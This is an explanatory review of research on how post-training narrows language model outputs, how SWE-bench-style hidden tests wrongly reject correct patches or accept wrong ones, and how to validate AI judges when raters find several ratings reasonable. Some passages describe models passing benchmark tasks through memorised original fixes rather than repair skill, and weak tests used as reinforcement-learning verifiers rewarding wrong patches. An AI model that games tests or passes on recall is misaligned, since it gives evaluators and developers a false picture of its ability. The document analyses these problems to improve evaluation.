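The main test used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In four more collections, the preferred answer was also the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those four was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, so it isn't direct evidence about human taste.

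The evidence for a preference is good, but it is less clear that the bias explains much of the collapse. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may well be more predictable, so α probably partly reflects real differences in quality. The formula also uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token. For one-word answers the two are about the same, and with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7. A colour that was twice as common as another would become about 100 times as common. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the same estimate gives an exponent of only about 1.06, so the size of the effect on long answers is still uncertain.

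The proposed remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a plain list of five, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities, so nearly all the benefit for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

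*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that just asks for all the answers, and found that the method did about as well or worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 50 answers, the simple prompt covered 89.8% of the answers to a set of easy questions, compared with 84.3% for a version that added probabilities. With a small Llama model, adding probabilities helped slightly. Longer lists also take more computation, and weaker models sometimes write worse answers when they produce several at once.

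Still, both prompts work. If a model can list dozens of good answers on request, training has mostly changed which one it gives when the user asks for a single answer, and hasn't erased the others.

### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured how much current models repeat themselves and each other. They picked 100 open-ended requests from INFINITY-CHAT and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting detailed results for 25 models. They used a separate program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed how similar the embeddings were. For 79% of the pairs of one model and one request, the average similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8.

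More random sampling helped only a little. With a method designed to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 71% and 82%. Across all models, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Most of the 25 models' 1,250 metaphors about time likened it to a river, and most of the rest likened it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same whole phrases to describe an iPhone case.

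Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, so the embeddings don't produce high scores for all text. But such pairs usually answer different requests. Two descriptions of the same phone case have to mention a phone and a case, so they would score well above 0.2 even if two people had written them independently. Jiang and colleagues note that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. A matched baseline would use people's answers to the same 100 requests. Without one, the figures can't show how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from the task.

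*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites NoveltyBench, a test on which leading models produced significantly fewer distinct answers than human writers. This result and the verbatim overlaps between models from different companies make real narrowing likely, but they don't identify its cause. Jiang and colleagues did not test models before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained network into an assistant. They suggest that shared data or training on other models' output may explain the overlap. Typicality bias could also explain it.

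The researchers also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item. People gave 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and 12,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over all the options. The researchers then compared the average human judgement with scores from 6 reward models, 4 AI judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was the probability the model gave the answer. The scores correlated substantially less with human judgements when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality, or only answers on which people disagreed.

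Part of this drop would happen with any grader. If most answers in a subset are about equally good, the differences between their average ratings are largely noise, which no grader can predict. For example, if individual ratings typically vary by one point, an average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 points, so smaller true differences are hard to detect. A more direct test would check whether a reward model gives closer scores to two answers when people judge them equally good, as the Ties section of RewardBench 2 does for simple factual questions. The disagreement result points to a more basic limit of using a single score. An answer that half the raters love and half dislike can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable.

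### When in training the variety disappears

If rewarding winners were the main cause of narrowing, most of the narrowing should happen during preference training and reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of its value in the pretrained model.

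| Version of Olmo 3 | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, the largest loss of variety came from demonstrations, before any comparison of two answers. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the loss. The Instruct version started from the Think model after its demonstrations and then trained on a broader mixture, which restored some of the lost variety. Instruct therefore had more variety left when DPO began, and DPO removed more from it than from Think. DPO's small effect in Think doesn't show that preference training is harmless, because little variety was left by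 then.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Tulu 3 models. On a poetry task, diversity fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO. Demonstrations accounted for most of the loss, but DPO roughly halved what remained. Formatting may also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that structure a chat prompt narrow a model's answers to open-ended requests, even when sampling is very random.

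Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, and was worth losing. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in wrong programs.

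Creative writing is harder to judge. The 16 stories that the pretrained model wrote for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. After full post-training, they were only about as varied as 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the fully post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's. The judge may also favor familiar text, but a 97% win rate probably reflects a real improvement as well.

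### Models can also be too varied

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han challenge the view that language models are inherently too uniform. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's figure by people's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a higher ratio means it is too uniform, and a lower ratio means it is too varied. For example, if people named each of seven colours equally often, two of their answers would match one time in seven. A model that always said "red" would match every time, so its ratio would be 7.

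The researchers tested four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Three models' answers varied less than people's, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, while the fourth model started close to human variety. For programming, the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches, and the median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from the two Qwen models were more varied than those written by people, and programs from the two Gemma models were less varied.

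The researchers then trained each model on what people had actually answered or written. Ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Small amounts of data could move ratios further from 1, and one model's median ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back. The researchers also proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities can never exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must have about as much variety as they do.

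This fits the Olmo 3 results well. Training on demonstrations moves a model towards whoever wrote them, so its answers become more varied when thousands of different people wrote them and less varied when two similar chatbots did. But the experiments did not include preference training, where more data wouldn't have the same effect. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would estimate a 60–40 split in preferences perfectly, and the best policy at β = 0.1 would still turn it into 58 to 1.

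A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answers. If 80% of a group say yes and 20% say no, two people chosen at random give the same answer 68% of the time. If a model says yes 20% of the time and no 80% of the time, two of its answers also match 68% of the time, so its ratio is 1 even though it misrepresents the group.

### When narrowing does harm

A person who asks for a colour of the rainbow and gets "red" loses nothing, even if everyone else gets "red" too. For many tasks, consistency is a benefit. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the pretrained Olmo 3 model and its trained versions could nearly all reach the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. But the pretrained model was right on only 56% of single attempts, compared with 93% for the Think version, so the narrower Think version is the better choice for someone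 who wants one correct answer.

Variety matters when one person needs several answers. About 15% of the open-ended requests in INFINITY-CHAT involved brainstorming, where a second idea that repeats the first is useless. Variety also matters to developers who use a model to write training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, trained smaller models on them, and tested those on three benchmarks. Average accuracy was 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, below the 32.8% baseline, and 37.5% after training on problems from the best version of Verbalized Sampling.

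Harm can also arise when many users each get an acceptable answer but the answers are too similar. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, give the example of investment teams that ask the same model for advice. Each recommendation may be reasonable, but if every team buys the same thing, they could all lose money together. Moon and colleagues raise this risk but did not measure it.

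People's needs also differ in ways a request may leave out. Hu and colleagues mention the question "What book should I read next?", which models tend to answer in ways that suit one kind of reader. Asking each person what they like to read would serve them better, whereas recommending random books would only add variety.

In some tasks the user needs the whole distribution of answers to be right. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Any of the ten numbers is an acceptable reply, but a lottery that relied on the model would be unfair. Simulated surveys have the same problem, since each opinion may be plausible while the totals are wrong. A grader that scores one answer at a time can't detect either error.

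## Why do benchmarks mark correct answers wrong?

Graders also misjudge individual answers. Benchmark builders often have only one correct answer when they write the scoring rule, and a rule that fits that answer too closely rejects others that are just as good. The best evidence comes from software repair, where many programs can fix the same bug and anyone can rerun the tests.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

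SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model has to write a patch, or change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how hidden tests grade the patch. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass with the patch. The rest, known as regression tests, pass on the old code and must keep passing. A patch that fails any test gets no credit.

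The tests usually come from the developers who originally fixed the bug, who submit them with the new code to show that it works. These developers have no reason to check whether the tests would accept somebody else's fix. If their code shows an error message, the test may require that exact wording, even though other wording would work just as well. Such a test is overspecified, meaning that it rejects correct answers because it checks details that the task never stated.

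A bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, led to one such test. Django's SelectDateWidget is a form element in which visitors pick a day, month and year. In March 2023, Slak reported in *Users can trigger a crash in views using forms.DateField with SelectDateWidget* that anyone could crash a page with this element by requesting the year 1234567821345678. Python can't fit a number that large into a date and raises an OverflowError, which the widget's code did not catch.

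Slak did not specify what the widget should return instead of crashing. The benchmark task built on this report, django-16667, has a hidden test that requires the exact string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a developer could reasonably return something else. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns the values the visitor submitted. A patch that does the same for huge years stops the crash but fails the test. A model can pass only by guessing "0-0-0" or reproducing it from Django code in its training data, and neither shows much skill at repairing software.

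### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the company kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it reported that many faulty tests remained. It had asked at least six experienced engineers to examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

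In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the original developers had added but the task description didn't mention, so a working patch without a function of that name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one task came from a repair that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description included only one of the bugs, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

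The 138 tasks were the hard ones, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may well be higher, because o3 could have passed some strict tests by happening to make the same choices as the original developers.

Strict tests also favour models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue text for at least some tasks. A higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the original projects. OpenAI stopped reporting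 results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Aggarwal and Hu date to July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated them, and a researcher who read the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. This may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

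Besides those with strict tests, the "broken" tasks include some with prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour and some with tests that checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers judged this lack of checks to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach 80.3%, even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. On tasks with strict tests, the model must have made the expected choices by luck, by inferring them from the surrounding code or from memory.

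### Can AI judges find strict tests?

An audit with six engineers per task takes a lot of expert time, and each new benchmark needs its own. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu tested a less labor-intensive method. They asked two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the issue, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The judges then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether every correct patch these developers might write would pass the tests.

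| Score | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the issue describes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as the exact wording of a message |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as the name of an internal function |

The judges saw the issue and the tests but not the original fix, since seeing it might have led them to treat it as the only solution. A task counted as overspecified only if both judges gave it a 3 or a 4.

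To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers used tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks came from earlier human audits. For the sound ones, the researchers chose tasks whose tests all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had approved, and which at least 90% of the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard had solved with clearly different patches. On 206 tasks not used to write the instructions, the judges correctly flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone correctly flagged 94% but wrongly flagged 18%.

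The 4% is four tasks, and these may not be mistakes. In each, both judges pointed to a real choice that the issue left open, such as the order of a list or the text of an error message. Nearly all the leading systems happened to choose the option the test required. A task like this doesn't distort the leaderboard, but a developer who chose differently would still fail it. The tasks used to check the judges were clear examples of either kind, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline tasks.

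Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges flagged sound tasks there. On Verified, the 30 best systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but this doesn't explain the gap. Even among tasks that reviewers thought would take less than 15 minutes, the systems solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

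### Loosening the tests

A low pass rate doesn't show that the rejected patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests of flagged tasks to remove any requirements the issue left open. For example, one issue was a request to make a form field show its maximum length in the page's HTML again. The original test checked for the integer 255 inside the program, so it failed patches that stored the text "255", even though they produced the same web page. The new test checked for the number in the page itself.

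The researchers accepted a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the original fix and other previously passing patches still passed it. They then used the loosened tests to regrade 2,186 failed patches that had passed the regression tests, all from the 30 best systems, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

Weakening any test will let more patches pass, so the researchers also needed a comparison. They told the model to loosen one requirement in the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and on the other 74 only 8% of the patches passed. The researchers read some of the newly passing patches from the five tasks. In four of these tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected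 them.

The control suggests that loosening the tests let some wrong patches through on the flagged tasks too. Subtracting 29% from 61% would not give the share of correct patches, because the two groups of tasks differ and a few tasks dominate the control. In a further comparison, the model received the same instructions for both groups, without the judges' comments, and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed none of the tests on the 79 unflagged tasks, while on the flagged tasks 49% of the patches that had failed now passed. This is good evidence that the judges' flags identify a real difference, though it isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also edited the tests.

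If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 systems would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 systems would change rank. Some of these patches are probably wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu treat the gains as upper bounds.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Hidden tests can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 best systems, and wrote stronger tests with the help of GPT-5. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), including at least one patch for half of the 500 tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

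GPT-5 first writes tests for parts of the code that the repair affects but the original tests never run. It then writes deliberately faulty versions of the original fix. When a faulty version passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches. Of these, 47 had logic errors, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

A stronger test isn't always obviously fair. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the issue asks developers to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which needs the password as text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if a site's settings held the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone could object that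 the new test is itself overspecified. Whether the test is fair depends on whether a competent developer should have thought of that case, the same judgement that separates a 2 from a 3 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale.

The researchers checked the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they depended on details of the original fix. They corrected these tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total, so the evidence that the original tests were weak doesn't depend on the disputed cases.

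### Why loosening and tightening belong together

Let A be the set of acceptable patches for a task, and let T be the set of patches that the tests accept. The tests wrongly reject patches that are in A but not in T, and wrongly accept patches that are in T but not in A. Loosening the tests enlarges T, which can remove wrong rejections but add wrong acceptances, and tightening them can do the reverse. A test could avoid all wrong rejections by accepting every patch, or all wrong acceptances by accepting only the original fix, but it would be useless in either case.

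The overall pass rate doesn't show these errors. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests pass 40 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 60%, the same as the true share of correct patches, but 40 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If a developer uses the same tests as a verifier in reinforcement learning, the policy gets no reward for 20 correct patches and full reward for 20 wrong ones.

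Correcting tests in only one direction can also mislead people who compare systems. A system combining the coding agent Trae with ByteDance's Doubao model had solved 394 of the 500 tasks. It fell from first place to fifth under the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues, but rose from third to first under the looser tests of Aggarwal and Hu, whose leaderboard included some newer entries. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the system had been ranked too high, and the second that it had been ranked too low. The two corrections can't be added together, because some patches that pass the looser tests might fail the stronger ones, which neither study checked.

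The safeguards in the loosening experiment mostly protect against tests that are still too strict or no longer detect the bug, and don't protect well against tests that are too loose. One issue was a request to move the data stored by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to a standard location, ~/.local/share/pylint. The original test required a different folder, so a patch that followed the issue failed, and none of the 30 best systems passed. After loosening, all 30 patches passed. But the new test accepts almost any full path that includes the name pylint, including /tmp/pylint, which nothing in the issue supports.

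A better check would use two collections of patches for each task, one of correct patches written in different ways and one of plausible wrong patches. After any change to the tests, the benchmark's developers would run both collections to see whether the tests now rejected more correct patches or accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues do part of this. They have three AI models vote on whether each altered version of the original fix still does the same job. GPT-5 then loosens the test if an equivalent version fails, and adds a new test if a faulty version passes. But 53 tasks still needed correction by hand, so the altered versions evidently didn't cover all the ways to write a correct patch.

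Developers can also keep the test and add the missing detail to the task. If the Django issue had asked for "0-0-0", the test would have been fair. But this narrows the set of acceptable answers, so the benchmark no longer measures how a model handles an open choice. The added detail also has to be thorough. The task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro already list many required names and messages, but the AI judges still flagged 35% of its tasks.

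Until someone repairs the tests, leaderboard readers at least need to know about the faults. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks. A second score would be especially useful to a buyer choosing between two systems a few points apart, since both corrections changed the rank of nearly every system.

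### Grading against one reference answer

Outside programming, a grader often has a single reference answer instead of tests. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects AI markers, using GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark was the standard. Five AI models then marked the same answers, with and without the official solution.

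In one question, GPT-3.5 had to estimate how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor space. The official solution was 600,000, but a range of answers is reasonable because the result depends on assumptions such as shelf depth. The human markers gave GPT-3.5's estimate full marks, and all five AI models gave it zero. Another question was how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official solution was 9.4 yards. The human markers accepted GPT-3.5's more exact figure of 9.361 yards, but all five models gave it zero, although they had not seen the official solution.

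Without the official solutions, nine answers got zero from all five models and full marks from people. With the solutions, twelve did. The number of answers that all five models accepted but people gave zero fell from 13 to 2. These are small numbers, and the instructions that came with the solutions also told the models to be strict, which may explain part of the increase from nine to twelve. But a larger comparison shows a similar pattern. Over all the questions, the solutions reduced the models' average error from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the error stayed about the same, at 7.9% without the solutions and 8.4% with them.

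So a reference answer mainly helps a grader catch wrong answers. It shows only one acceptable answer, and the grader still has to work out how far another can differ from it. Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions, made by changes such as doubling the main number. The average error rose to 31.6%, and on five longer questions all five models gave zero to an answer that people had marked as fully correct. The models had to reply with only a mark, so they might do better if they could check the physics in writing first.

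The same imbalance appears in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, used an AI judge to compare GPT-4o's answers with official ones. People disagreed with the judge on 11.7% of the answers, and in nearly all of these cases the judge had rejected an answer that people accepted. The judge accepted 3% of the answers that people considered incorrect but rejected 15% of those they considered correct, often because they were accurate but less specific than the official answer.

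*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several AI judges can't remove an error they share, such as low scores for correct answers missing from the reference list they all use. But without any references, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers.

A rubric can describe what a correct answer must do without giving an example of one. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tried this for software repair in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. An AI agent read each project's unrepaired code and wrote a weighted list of requirements that any correct patch should meet. A second model checked each patch against the list without running the code. On tasks with both passing and failing patches, a passing patch scored higher than a failing one about 83% of the time.

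Among patches that passed the tests, the rubrics also gave higher scores to those that resembled the original fix, even though the agent knew only how many lines the fix had changed. A model that only reads a patch can also miss errors that running the code would immediately reveal. The 83% is hard to interpret because Gerek and colleagues used the tests of SWE-bench Verified as the standard. A rubric that correctly accepted the django-16667 patch that returns the visitor's own numbers would lose points because the test rejects that patch.

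## What changes when raters may pick every reasonable rating?

Developers also need a standard for choosing an AI judge, a language model that rates other models' answers in place of people. They usually have several people rate a sample of answers, for example as toxic or not toxic, and reduce the ratings of each answer to one gold label, often by majority vote. They then choose the judge whose ratings match the gold labels most often.

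This check makes sense if every answer has one correct rating. But a rater who knows both meanings of "Cheesehead" could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. If the rater has to pick one, there is no record that the other seemed just as good. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens to the check in such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. In earlier work, Guerdan and colleagues attributed the problem to tasks that leave out context or rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

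### How response sets become forced choices

A response set contains all the options that a rater considers reasonable for an item. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: yes only, no only, and both. Guerdan and colleagues treat a forced choice as the result of two things, the rater's response set and the rater's habit of choosing when the set has more than one option. They write this as

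O = Fθ.

Here θ lists the share of raters with each response set, F is a table of how often raters with a given set choose each option, and O lists the resulting share of forced-choice votes for each option.

Suppose people and an AI judge rate whether a comment is toxic, and their response sets are identical, meaning they consider the same ratings reasonable. When both ratings seem reasonable but they must pick one, people choose "toxic" 80% of the time and the judge chooses "not toxic" 80% of the time. The judge's choices can be split this way because its answers can change from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that this variation is considerable in AI judges' scores.

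| Response set | Share, for people and judge alike | People choose "toxic" | Judge chooses "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic only | 30% | always | always |
| Not toxic only | 20% | never | never |
| Both | 50% | 80% of the time | 20% of the time |
| All forced choices | | 70% | 40% |

Most people label a comment "toxic", but the judge labels it "not toxic". If this happens on many comments, the judge will look unreliable even though its set of reasonable labels for each comment matches theirs.

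A worse judge can score better when raters must pick one rating. Suppose a judge answers "toxic" 70% of the time and never marks both options as reasonable. Its forced choices match people's exactly, so it wins the usual comparison. But 70% of people consider "not toxic" a reasonable rating of this comment, and the judge accepts that rating only 30% of the time.

More raters would not reveal the mistake. Even a developer who knew that people choose "toxic" 80% of the time when torn could not work out the response sets from the 70% of votes for "toxic". Those votes are consistent with any share of people accepting both ratings, from 0% to 87.5%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form can meet this condition with a "maybe" option, as long as raters know to use it whenever yes and no both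 seem reasonable. A scale from 1 to 5 would need 31 options, so it is easier to let raters tick several boxes.

Raters also make mistakes, which the framework represents with a second table applied before F. In simulations, even a 30% error rate usually affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice habits did. Mistakes in the human ratings affect every judge's measured agreement, so they often don't change how the judges rank. Forced-choice habits differ from judge to judge, so they can change the ranking.

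### Measuring a judge by its decisions

If gold labels are the problem, agreement with them can't show which judge is best. Guerdan and colleagues look instead at the decisions a developer would make with the ratings. The developer sets a threshold τ, and a comment counts as toxic when more than that share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. In the example, 80% of people do, so the comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, but not at 0.9.

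Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge's ratings and people's ratings lead to the same decision. The judge with identical response sets always has perfect consistency. The other judge accepts "toxic" only 70% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.75, using its ratings would let through a comment that using people's ratings would block. Guerdan and colleagues also measure how far a judge misestimates the overall share of toxic items.

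The threshold for blocking a comment is a policy decision. A website for children might block a comment if a fifth of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable rating, while a forum for political debate might require a large majority. When raters must pick only one rating, those who are torn make this decision privately, and nobody else can see or change it.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an illustration accompanying their code, the forced-choice method ranks the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

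An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how such a percentage can arise. It compared five judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability β that a rater who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. With β at 0.3, choosing the judge that agreed most with the majority label meant choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a decision consistency of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for Mistral Small. The gap of 0.29 is about 34% of 0.84, and 34% was that version's headline figure.

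The result depends on β. With β at 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge at 0.61 and Mistral Small scored 0.06. With β at 0.4, Mistral Small had a perfect score. The threshold may explain this. If a share p of raters choose "toxic", the share who would accept it is p + β(1 − p). At a threshold of 0.5, half the raters have to choose "toxic" when β is 0, but one in six is enough when β is 0.4. A judge that calls almost everything toxic would therefore score better as β rises, even if it understood the comments poorly. So developers should measure how often people accept a second rating instead of assuming it.

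### What Guerdan and colleagues recommend

Guerdan and colleagues advise using a form that covers every response set where possible. In their simulations, selecting judges with one rating per item on a complete form worked as well as using three ratings per item on an incomplete one. Otherwise, they suggest collecting response sets and comparing judges by mean squared error. This is the average, across options, of the squared difference between the share of people who accept an option and the share of the judge's ratings that include it. In the toxicity example, the judge whose response sets match people's has an error of 0. The other judge is off by 0.1 on "toxic" and 0.4 on "not toxic", so its error is 0.085.

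This measure can also fail. In the Civil Comments case with β at 0, it selected Mistral Small, whose decision consistency was about 90% lower than the best judge's. Mean squared error measures how close a judge is to people's shares on average, but a decision depends only on which side of the threshold a share falls. A developer who already knows the threshold could compare judges directly on decision consistency.

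Developers can still use old forced-choice ratings. According to Guerdan and colleagues, about 100 items rated with both forced choices and response sets are enough to reconstruct the response-set shares reasonably well. Developers who can't collect those can check whether the same judge ranks first across a range of values for β. As a last resort, they can use a measure that compares the full spread of votes, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, instead of only the majority labels. Such a measure distinguishes a 55–45 split from a unanimous vote, but it can't recover response sets either.

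Ticking every reasonable rating may be quicker than struggling to choose one when there are only two or three options, and slower when there are many. Guerdan and colleagues leave this question to further research. They also respond to the worry that raters will tick everything and make the data useless, arguing that forcing a choice only hides raters' uncertainty. That is a good answer for raters who have thought about the item, but a rater who ticks both boxes to finish sooner leaves the same record as one who considered the item and found both ratings reasonable.

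### What a disagreement means

When raters must choose one rating and their votes on a comment split evenly, half may be sure it is toxic and half sure it is not, or all of them may find both ratings reasonable and pick one at random. If raters can instead give a response set, meaning every rating they find reasonable, each option is accepted by 50% of raters in the first case and 100% in the second.

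Some raters may have no opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. The paper draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as answers to a misread question. It treats the remaining answers as genuine preferences.

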